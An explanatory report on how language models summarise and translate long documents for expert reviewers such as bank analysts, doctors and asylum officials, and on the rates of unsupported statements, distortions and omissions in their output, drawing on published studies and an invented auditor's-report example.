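# Language-model summaries and translations of long documents as inputs to expert judgement

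## How language models summarise and translate long documents for experts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, and the same model can then answer a question, translate a letter or condense a long document into a page. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

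People who judge cases from files increasingly read a language model's summary before the file, or instead of it. In asylum casework, a model condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, and an official decides the claim. In medicine, a model drafts a summary of the patient's notes, and a doctor signs it and chooses the treatment. In banking, a model gathers facts about a prospective customer or borrower, and an analyst decides whether to take the risk. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* describes a trial programme in which ten banks tested such uses and others. In financial supervision, a model shortens the reports that firms file, and a supervisor judges whether something is wrong at the firm.

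The finance industry tends to describe language models as help for experts. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, reports on a June 2024 workshop at which most participants stressed that the models augment experts and do not replace them. When asked where the models held most promise for financial decisions, participants most often named summarising and managing documents. On this view, the expert, whom this report calls the reviewer, still makes the judgement and answers for it. The information the reviewer has to work with depends on how the model got from the source (the document or set of documents it works from) to the text the reviewer reads.

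### Summaries, translations and an invented example

An extractive summary copies sentences word for word from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. Older software mostly produced extractive summaries, as *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) recounts, and language models mostly produce abstractive ones. The same paper separates generic summaries, which give an overview, from query-focused ones, which address a particular reader's question. An extractive summary can mislead by what it leaves out, but every sentence in it appears in the source. Each sentence in an abstractive summary is a new statement, so it may not match the source.

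Unlike a summary, a translation should include everything in the source, but the model still writes every sentence anew. A model can also read a document in one language and write a short summary in another, in which case no full translation exists for anyone to consult.

Suppose a company wants to open an account at a bank, and its file contains a 120-page auditor's report in Portuguese. A language model summarises the report in two pages of English for the bank's analyst. On page 87 of the report, a four-line note to the accounts discloses that the company has lent money to a relative of one of its directors. The balance sheet, on page 31, includes the loan only as part of a larger sum under "other receivables". The loan matters a good deal to the bank's decision because company money has gone to a person close to those in charge. The analyst would want to know the terms of the loan and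 whether anybody expects it to be repaid.

### How much a model can take in

A model can work only with the text in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. The window has to hold the user's instructions, the source document and the model's answer. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 English words.

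The leading models of 2026 take in about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000, and Google gives Gemini 4 a window of 1,048,576. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate the auditor's report comes to some 48,000 tokens (Portuguese may need a few more), or about a twentieth of the window. According to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, common models held between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens when the Hong Kong banks began their trials, so the report would not have fitted in the smallest of them.

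Output limits are tighter than input limits, which matters for translation. Google caps an ordinary Gemini 4 answer at 65,536 tokens, or half that if the program asks to receive the whole answer at once. A full English translation of the 120 pages might therefore need several answers, unless the user uses a separate mode for very long answers.

### One pass over the whole text

The simplest method is to put the entire source into the model's context window with an instruction to summarise or translate it. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes this as the default starting point.

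Information can be lost before the model reads a document. Software must first convert the file into a form the model can process, which may degrade scanned pages and charts. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) points out that reducing images to text loses part of what a question may depend on. Information can also be lost when a source exceeds the model's context window. If a program sends Anthropic a request that is too long, Anthropic rejects it with an error message, so the problem is visible, but chat products may instead drop the oldest text as new text arrives.

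A passage's position can affect whether it gets into the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes both a bias towards whatever comes first and poorer handling of material in the middle. Length also matters. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Scores covering the full range were on average 24.3% lower than scores covering only texts up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, the steadiest model, lost 8.5%. Some of the average drop is an artefact, because the testers cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model's context window. The tests also left out open-ended summaries because there was no reliable way to score them, and newer models have since appeared. The steep losses near a million tokens hardly apply to a single report of 48,000 tokens, but are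 more relevant to a customer file of thousands of pages.

An experiment with company filings is more worrying for the 120-page report. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) wrote one risk disclosure for each of twelve American companies, such as a settlement payment or a limit in a loan agreement, and placed it in a filing. To measure the disclosure's effect, they asked a model for an investment judgement, then asked again with neutral text in place of the disclosure. In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the disclosure raised the model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. The effect shrank as the researchers padded the filing with unrelated text, and it became indistinguishable from noise somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Yet at 128,000 tokens the same model could still state the disclosed facts for all twelve companies when asked directly.

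In stronger models, the effect persisted at greater lengths. The largest openly available model still showed an effect of 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens, while a more capable commercial model lost about half of its response. The study covered only twelve companies and tested investment judgements rather than summaries, but it casts doubt on a natural way to check a summary, which is to ask the model about a detail in the document. If an analyst asks about the loan on page 87 and gets a correct answer, that shows the model can find the note, but not that the note had any weight when the model wrote its two pages. Finding one fact on request is also easier than summarising. Google Cloud reports accuracy of about 99% for a single item and warns that it falls when a request needs several. A summary needs dozens of items that nobody has specified.

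Finally, the model has to select what to include. A two-page summary of a 120-page document must leave out nearly everything, and the model can easily drop four lines in a note even if it has processed them well.

### Splitting the text and merging partial summaries

Before context windows grew, long documents had to be split into pieces, and smaller models still need this. In the *CourtPressGER* (2025) experiments on German court decisions, GPT-4o could process a whole decision at once, but smaller models could not. Documents have also been split for the sake of quality. *AstroMLab 5* (2025), which summarised some 400,000 astrophysics papers, began in late 2023 by giving models entire papers, but switched to pieces of about 10,000 characters after finding that the summaries often omitted important details.

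*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Software cuts the source into chunks of fixed length (8,000 tokens in the paper's tests), and the model summarises each chunk separately. The software then joins neighbouring summaries into groups up to a set length, and the model summarises each group. This repeats until one summary remains. The auditor's report would make six chunks of about twenty pages, with page 87 in the fifth.

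Cutting a document into chunks can split a fact so that no chunk contains all of it, as *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) observes. Here the balance sheet on page 31 is in the second chunk and the note that explains it is in the fifth, so the model never processes them together at the first stage. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority recommends cutting at natural boundaries, such as between the clauses of a loan agreement. This helps a little, but it can't keep together two passages that are 56 pages apart.

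The loan is most likely to be lost in the first round of summaries. The model condenses pages 81 to 100 without seeing the other hundred pages, and if it leaves the note out, later steps can't restore it because they work only from the summaries. Liu and Liu tried a generic version of this method on their filings. The disclosure lost its influence at every length, even at 2,000 tokens, because the model had already left it out of its own notes.

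Each merge is another chance to lose or alter something. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes a variant in which the model revises one running summary after every chunk, so material from the opening pages is rewritten each time. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) compares one-at-a-time merging with merging in pairs for a related task, combining retrieved passages. With twenty passages, merging one at a time can rewrite the same passage nineteen times, while merging in pairs needs at most five rounds.

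Ou and Lapata tried to remedy this by giving the model original passages at each merge, either alongside the partial summaries or in their place. On American court files and novels of more than 100,000 tokens, this improved automatic scores for faithfulness to the source with two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model. But some procedure must pick the passages, and if it passes over a note that the partial summaries left out, the final summary will still omit it.

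### Retrieving passages to answer set questions

The third method, called retrieval-augmented generation, starts from questions. For example, a bank might ask who owns each company that applies to it, where the company's money comes from, and whether it has lent any to people connected with its directors. Software cuts the source into chunks, as before, and turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question, picks the few chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and passes only those chunks to the model, which writes the answer.

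Retrieving relevant passages can work better than reading a whole document in a single pass. *FinSAgent* (2026) compares the two approaches on questions about company filings. A model with the entire filing in its context window got 64 of 143 questions fully right and averaged 2.98 for correctness, against 3.32 for a system that planned its searches and retrieved passages. The retrieval system's developers made the comparison, but they chose questions that ought to favour the single pass, since the evidence was usually inside one annual report.

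Most of what gets lost this way never reaches the model. If the bank's list has no question about loans to insiders, the search won't retrieve page 87. If the list does include that question, the search may still rank the note below the cut-off, and in this case it has to match an English question to a Portuguese passage. Position can matter again. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) cites evidence that retrieval is worse when the relevant content comes late in a text. When the search returns the wrong chunks, the model may answer that the company has made no such loan, even though it received only a few pages that did not mention one.

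Liu and Liu found a fix that borrows from this approach. They had the model extract the key facts of the disclosure and placed them directly before the request for a judgement, while keeping the filing in the context window. At 128,000 tokens, the disclosure then moved the judgement by 8.5 points. This method depends on knowing which disclosure to extract, as the researchers did, so a bank can use it for risks it has already listed.

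### Three kinds of error

Whatever the method, the finished text can go wrong in three ways.

An unsupported statement is one that has no basis in the source. For example, the analyst may read in the summary that the company owns a subsidiary in Madeira when the auditor's report mentions no subsidiary. Many writers call such a statement a hallucination.

A distortion changes the strength, scope or certainty of a claim in the source document. For example, a model distorts an auditors' report if the auditors write that the company expects to renew a credit line next spring and the model writes that the company has already renewed it.

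An omission is a fact that matters for the reader's task and appears in the source but is missing from the model's text. For example, the summary does not mention the loan on page 87. If it had mentioned a loan "to a third party", the error would be a distortion instead. Leaving out the address of the auditors' office is not an error, because the analyst doesn't need it, so identifying an omission requires knowing what the reader needs.

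The analyst can find the errors about the subsidiary and the credit line by checking those sentences against the report, but the summary has no sentence about the missing loan for her to check. She could confirm that every line of the two pages matches the Portuguese original without ever opening page 87.

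## Unsupported and distorted statements in summaries

Whether a statement in a summary is supported depends only on the source. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, use a definition that covers whole texts, in which a summary agrees with its source if everything in it appears accurately in the source, without contradiction. A statement that the company in the earlier example owns a subsidiary in Madeira is therefore unsupported if the auditor's report doesn't mention one, even if the company does own one. If the report gives a wrong sales figure, a summary that repeats it is fully supported.

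### Checking one claim at a time

A two-page summary is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so researchers usually break it into single claims and check each one. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines such a claim as a minimal, indivisible fact about a property of one thing or a relationship between things. The claim must also make sense without the surrounding sentences, so "It has renewed the line" becomes "The company has renewed its credit line". A person or a second language model (an LLM judge) then looks for a passage in the source that supports the claim. The error rate is the share of claims with no such passage.

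The number of claims in a text depends on the method used to split it. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about an athlete who won a medal at the European Championships in 1986, which could count as one claim or three (the medal, the event and the year). It also cites a comparison in which different splitting methods produced between 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography on average. One false claim in a biography could therefore mean an error rate of about 5% or about 3%, depending on the method.

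A claim that is true but absent from the source fails the test, as it should. Suppose the model adds that the company's biggest customer went bankrupt last year, which newspapers reported but the auditors didn't mention. The claim is useful, but the analyst will believe that the auditors knew of the bankruptcy and took it into account.

Other additions are harder to classify. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani et al., 2026), a study from a software vendor's research team, checked notes that a model had written from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. One patient took Zestril, and the note listed lisinopril, the generic name for the same drug. A strict LLM judge flagged it. The researchers then gave the judge a more lenient procedure, under which a claim counts as unsupported only if the conversation contains no direct mention, synonym or paraphrase of it and a clinician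 could not reasonably infer it.

That seems right for drug names but more doubtful for diagnoses. In the same example, the doctor suspected an ulcer and ordered tests without naming a diagnosis, but the note recorded "Peptic ulcer disease". The lenient judge accepted this as a valid inference, although the note is more certain than the doctor was. A bank analyst or an asylum official often needs to know exactly what somebody stated and how firmly, so a standard that accepts plausible inferences would suit them badly.

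A summary can also be misleading when the source supports each of its statements. Suppose the finance director resigned in March and the auditors found an accounting error in May. A summary that mentions the error before the resignation suggests that the error forced the director out.

Zheng and colleagues built 1,303 test cases on this principle from recaps of television episodes and summaries of books. They had a model split each correct summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model retell the story as if things had happened in the new order. FactScore, a method that checks claims one at a time, used the small model GPT-4o mini and scored 50.45 at telling the correct summaries from the shuffled ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The same model scored only 64.23 when it judged the whole text at once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking,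 found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

### Conclusions that grow broader

Distortions are harder to catch than inventions because an analyst who checks a distorted statement will find a passage on the subject, and must then notice that the summary words it differently. There is good evidence that models produce many distortions.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries for conclusions broader than those in the source. The ten models that wrote the summaries, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were prominent in early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading medical and scientific journals and 100 full medical articles.

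Two coders read every source and every summary and marked a text as "generalised" if its results contained at least one of the following:

- a generic claim about a whole category, with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a finding in the present tense, where the past tense would tie it to the people studied
- a recommendation to act on the finding

A model overgeneralised when its summary contained such a claim and the source did not. For example, one trial found that dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

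Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the count rose to 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count was 31, not significantly higher than the abstracts' 20.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. Generalised conclusions were about as common in the experts' summaries as in the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, taken together, as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

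Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9. DeepSeek's count of such conclusions on the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Nobody has established why. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of word choice, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds by 76%.

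Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it turned "lowered the risk" into "lowers the risk", without judging whether the evidence would have justified the broader wording. Some of the cases they counted are surely harmless, but tense and scope matter a good deal in a bank's file, where "the company owed" and "the company owes" are different facts. Models may overgeneralise because they favour generic wording. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports a survey in which models rated generic conclusions more highly than laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly did not.

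Tests on models from 2026 suggest that outright invention has become rare but overstatement has not. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. The systems included GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini Deep Research. The researchers extracted the main conclusions from each report, gathered evidence for and against them from the cited documents, and had a model score each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading, which includes pure invention).

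The commercial systems scored 5 on fewer than 2% of their conclusions in every set of questions. Scores of 3 or more, which mean that the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence, were far more common. On the largest set, 27% of Sol's conclusions, 52% of Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini's scored 3 or more. Claude's good results in 2025 evidently can't be assumed to hold for later models or for this task.

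A recurring error was to combine supported claims into an unsupported conclusion. For example, one report concluded that using three techniques together would keep a very large model fast. The cited papers showed that each technique reduces computation in some settings, but none had tested the combination.

These percentages may be too high, since a human annotator confirmed only 62% of the conclusions that the model had scored at 3 or more. The task also resembles building a customer profile from many documents more than summarising one auditor's report, but the remedy that worked is of general interest. Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from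 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The instruction alone made little difference for Luna and reduced Sonnet 5's share to 44%. Unlike the vaguer demand for accuracy in 2025, it did not backfire.

### Errors in clinical notes

The most careful counts come from notes that models write after a medical consultation. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, using GPT-4 and transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors read each sentence and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found that 191 sentences, or 1.47%, lacked support in the transcript. Of these, 84 could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. (Omissions were more frequent, at 3.45% of the transcript's sentences.)

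Asgari and colleagues call all 191 sentences hallucinations, but only 82 were fabrications. Another 56 negated a relevant fact, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 asserted a cause that nobody had stated. These 109 sentences, more than half the total, are closer to distortions than to inventions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company developing this kind of software, and they tested a model from 2023.

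In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which draft the doctor's note from the conversation. The scribes produced 565 notes, most of them from August 2026. A language model proposed 13,678 possible errors and kept the 5,898 it rated important enough. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, with a third breaking ties, and 618 remained.

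At least one verified failure appeared in 177 notes (31.3% of the total). This counts failures of every kind, including omissions, which made up 23% of the findings. A doctor among the authors upheld 20 of 21 findings in a random sample, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another. The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date that a hospital system might have filled in. Excluding those findings, the share of notes with a failure is 24.8%.

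Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible, yet the note included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. It presented the patient's account as a clinician's observation. The same error in an asylum file would present an applicant's description of a scar as a medical finding.

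Other notes recorded plans as completed actions. A heart tracing that the clinic had not yet booked appeared as done. One clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but the note included "Thumb spica applied". These errors closely resemble the one about the credit line that the company only expected to renew, so there is good reason to look for them in financial summaries too, although the clinical error rates can't be assumed to apply there.

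It is less clear how people compare with models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists the usual reasons for thinking that models have largely solved summarization, and one is that their summaries contain fewer hallucinations than human-written ones. Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write some notes, which contained slightly more unsupported statements than the model's. But Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes. Perhaps models invent less than people on some tasks but overstate more. The comparison with NEJM Journal Watch would fit that, since it measured only overstatement and compared models with specialists who were writing carefully.

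### Why published rates differ so much

Published rates range from below 1% to above 90%, partly because studies count different units. Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% is a share of sentences, while Fox and colleagues' 31.3% is a share of notes. If each of the 191 faulty sentences in Asgari and colleagues' study had been in a different note, 42% of the 450 notes would have contained one. Measured per note, the two studies' rates may therefore be much closer.

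The measured error rate also depends on how strictly support is judged. On Vachhani and colleagues' 100 notes, the mean error rate was 35.2% with the strict judge, 9.1% with the lenient judge and 10.4% with human annotators.

Fox and colleagues measured how the strictness of the reviewing instructions affects the error count. They gave the same model 1,295 of their candidate errors, from 115 notes, under two different instructions. When told to refute a candidate whenever that was defensible, the model upheld 9.3% of the candidates, and 28% of the notes had at least one upheld error. When told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it upheld 79%, and 97% of the notes had at least one. Neither figure is the true rate, so a buyer who hears that a product makes errors in 5% of its summaries learns very little without knowing the instructions used to count them.

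Strict checking is also more likely to confirm errors that are easy to prove. In the full census, 24.6% of suspected fabrications survived attempts at refutation, compared with 4.5% of suspected cases where a plan or possibility was presented as fact. A reviewer can prove a fabrication by failing to find it in the source. Whether "we could try this" amounts to a decision is arguable, so reviewers applying the strict standard reject most such cases. Low published error rates may therefore understate distortions more than fabrications.

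Finally, some sources are harder to summarize accurately than others. Vectara, which sells tools for detecting hallucinations, publicly ranks models by the share of their summaries that its own detection model flags. In April 2025, that share was 1.2% for GPT-4.5 Preview. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives 11.94% for the same model under a different test. The articles behind Vectara's low figure were very short. Based on the median length in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), half of them would fit on half a printed page.

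Vectara replaced that test in late 2025 with one that includes articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The best model's rate was then 3.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%. Vectara found that rates generally rose with the length and complexity of the article. The Portuguese auditor's report, at 48,000 tokens, is longer than any article in the new test.

### From one sentence to a whole summary

An analyst relies on a whole summary, so a rate per sentence needs converting. Take an error rate of 1.5%, close to what Asgari and colleagues found, and a summary of 30 sentences, which is about the length of their notes. Each sentence has a 98.5% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, meaning that an error in one sentence makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 30 are correct is 0.985 multiplied by itself 30 times:

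1 − 0.985³⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

The whole note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one error. For errors that could have changed a patient's care, the rate is 0.65% per sentence, and the chance of at least one in the whole note is about 18%.

Errors probably cluster. A model that misreads one fact tends to repeat the mistake. Some notes in Fox and colleagues' census gave the patient a sex nobody had stated and kept to it throughout. Difficult sources also produce many errors at once. All 18 findings of an illness assigned to the wrong relative came from a single consultation. The model's setup also affects how many errors it makes. In one of Asgari and colleagues' 18 experiments, GPT-4 had to list the facts before it wrote the note, and that experiment accounted for 54 of the 191 faulty sentences.

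When errors cluster in this way, a given summary is less likely to contain one, although the average number of errors stays the same. In an extreme case, nine summaries in ten have no errors and the tenth has an error rate of 15% per sentence, which gives it four or five errors. The average rate is still 1.5% per sentence.

The errors in the census fall between that and independence. After merging duplicates, Fox and colleagues estimate that their 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. If these were scattered at random over the 565 notes, they would affect about 37% of them, but the actual share was 31.3%. Another way of merging duplicates leaves at least 352 errors, which would affect 46% of the notes if scattered at random, so the clustering may be stronger.

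Errors can also be unevenly spread within a summary. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that they gather towards the end of long summaries, at least with the four fairly small models it tested. This hardly changes the 36% chance of at least one error. If the error rate were 0.5% for the first twenty sentences and 3.5% for the last ten, the chance would be 37%. But the pattern gives the analyst a reason to read the second page as closely as the first. When errors cluster in particular summaries, an analyst who finds one wrong sentence should trust the other 29 less than before.

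## Omissions and what counts as one

The error rates above count only statements that appear in a summary, so they do not include omissions such as the loan on page 87. Omissions are harder to count because most of what a summary leaves out should be left out.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, split the problem into two judgements. They work with hospital records, where a sentence is salient if it belongs in the summary and covered if its content appears there. An omission is a fact that is salient and not covered. With the reader's task added, the definition reads:

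O(B, t) = { f ∈ S : sal(f, t) ≥ θ and cov(f, B) = 0 }

Each fact in the source has a salience to the reader's task, scored from 0 to 1, and a fact that scores above a cut-off deserves a place in the summary. It counts as an omission if it appears nowhere in the summary in any form. By this test the loan is an omission, while the address of the auditors' office falls below the cut-off.

Lin and colleagues define salience as the probability that a clinician would include the content, given the whole record. They take the 100 highest-ranked sentences instead of using a fixed threshold θ. Their formula has no term t for purpose because all their summaries serve the same one, to recount a hospital stay.

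Their data also show that a competent summary leaves out most of its source. They had a model compare 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital stays with the summaries clinicians wrote. The summaries directly stated the content of 5.9% of the sentences, indirectly reflected another 30.5%, and did not reflect the other 63.5% at all.

Researchers differ on whether a partly reported fact counts as covered. Lin and colleagues accept indirect coverage, so a summary can mention an illness without its duration and still pass. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, are stricter and count a fact as omitted if the source has "severe pain" and the summary has only "pain". Suppose the bank's summary mentions the loan but not that the borrower is a director's relative. The looser standard might pass it, although the family connection is the reason the loan matters.

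### Salience depends on the task

Schumacher and colleagues give the example of a patient who loves iceberg lettuce. A doctor can normally do without that fact, but it may be critical if the doctor suspects Listeria, a bacterial infection that people catch from food.

They therefore score each omitted fact by its importance to the diagnoses a doctor might consider. A critical fact scores 1 point, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1. A second score measures uniqueness. If three facts point to the same underlying problem, each scores a third of a point, since the doctor can miss one and still see the problem. A fact that stands alone scores a full point, even if the diagnosis it supports is unlikely. The higher of the two scores is used. The note on page 87 would score the full point, because no other passage in the auditor's report shows that money went to a director's family.

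The same two pages can be complete for one person at a bank and seriously incomplete for another, because the two can need different facts from that report. A credit officer wants to know whether the company will repay what it borrows, so the officer needs the loan's size and repayment date, the state of the credit line and any limit on further debt. A money-laundering analyst wants to know where money comes from and where it goes, so she needs the relative's name and country, and some idea of why a company would lend to that person. If the loan to the relative is small, the credit officer may not miss it. The analyst would, but she has little use for the debt limit.

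Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a hospital tool that gave the model one fixed instruction for every department. They attribute some of the tool's omissions to this, because emergency doctors and primary care doctors look for different things in a chart.

### Two reports with the same summary

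A second auditor's report might match the first word for word except on page 87, where the four-line note discloses a loan of the same size to an ordinary supplier on ordinary terms. The balance sheets would be the same, since both include the loan in "other receivables". A model might condense each report to two pages, leave out the note both times, and produce identical summaries.

The two reports have identical summaries, but only the first report's summary contains a serious omission. Neither an expert reader nor a second language model could tell from those two pages which report they summarize.

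An invented subsidiary also can't be exposed without the source, but there the summary at least tells the analyst what to search for.

*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) puts the underlying point in terms of information theory. Let X be the source, Z the summary made from it, and A the answer to a question somebody asks later. Then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary can never hold more information about the answer than its source did, and it may hold none. The same paper observes that later questions often turn on details that look unimportant at the time of writing, such as exact values, dates, negations and rejected options. Those are the details that bank analysts and asylum officials tend to ask about.

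*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) automates a test close to this thought experiment. The test swaps one fact in the source and leaves the summary unchanged, but someone must first choose the fact.

A fixed form helps a little with omissions. If the bank's form requires a line on loans to insiders and the model writes "none disclosed" when the document does disclose some, the omission becomes a false statement that the analyst can check. This works only for questions the bank thought to put on the form.

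Doctors who use AI scribes have another advantage, because they were at the appointment. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement by reading it but has to remember what was said to notice an omission, which gets harder after several more patients. An analyst who has never read the auditor's report can't use memory to notice what a summary leaves out.

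### Do judges agree on what matters?

A count of omissions is reliable only if the judgement of which details are important is reliable. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to their census of scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. The models' grades agreed with a kappa of 0.177.

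Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned grades at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If both judges used each of three grades equally often, they would agree on a third of the items by chance, and a kappa of 0.177 would mean they agreed on about 45%.

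With a written rubric that defined the grades, kappa rose to 0.662, or about 77% agreement under the same assumption. The rubric may not account for all of the increase, because the first test paired two generations of one developer's model on 171 details, while the second paired models from different developers on 683. The rubric also changed which details the models rated as important. One family's grades with the rubric matched its earlier grades at a kappa of only 0.39, and both models graded more severely with the rubric.

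Two clinicians also applied the rubric, each to a separate set of findings. Their grades matched the rubric-based grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. This is reassuring about consistency, but judges who share a rubric can agree and still be wrong, and a different hospital or bank might reasonably write a different rubric.

Experts also disagree when they judge whole summaries. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) used two legal experts' ratings, on a four-point scale, of how well 90 summaries of court opinions covered the important arguments. The experts' kappa was 0.46. Lin and colleagues' two clinicians reached 0.647 on the narrower question of whether a sentence's content appeared in a summary. Experts probably find it easier to agree on whether a summary includes a fact than on whether it should. Both figures give partial credit for near misses, so they aren't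 directly comparable with Fox and colleagues'.

### How often summaries omit something

Researchers study omissions far less than invented content. Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, searched the papers of the 2025 ACL conference, a leading venue for language technology, and found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission. Medicine has the best evidence, though its studies count different things.

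Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians who tried the chart tool in August and September 2024. Their comments on 147 summaries mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times. One physician complained that a summary left out the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although the assessment appeared in a note the model had summarised.

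These figures come from physicians' comments rather than a line-by-line audit. Physicians can report only the omissions they notice, so 46 is probably an undercount. The tool also used an old model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was limited to 8,192 tokens for its input and answer combined, so some relevant notes never reached it.

Newer evidence can have the same weakness. The medical reference service epocrates describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in which hospital doctors received drafts overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. The researchers concluded that such drafts carry minimal safety risk, but based this conclusion on outcomes the doctors reported.

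In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency notes with the original notes. The doctors found that 47 summaries omitted something relevant, 42 contained a hallucination and 10 contained an inaccuracy. The gap between omissions and hallucinations may be wider than these counts suggest, because 15 of the 48 hallucinations filled in words redacted to protect patients' identities.

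Most of the omissions looked harmless. Their average score for potential harm was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 7. Two scored 4, which means potential for permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the stroke protocol, and the other left out a measurement of eye pressure.

The comparison with an older model, GPT-3.5, is more worrying because it shows that a model can hallucinate less without omitting much less. With GPT-4, the number of summaries with inaccuracies fell from 36 to 10 and the number with hallucinations from 64 to 42, but the number with omissions fell only from 50 to 47. GPT-4's summaries were also much shorter, about 235 words against 370, which may have cancelled out an improvement in its choice of facts.

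In three audits of AI-written consultation notes, omissions made up more than half of all errors. Biro and colleagues found 83% for one commercial product and 54% for another. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, found 76.3% across five products. Kernberg and colleagues (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, found 86.3%. In the census of commercial scribes, omissions were only 23% of the findings, but Fox and colleagues think its strict rules probably led to an undercount.

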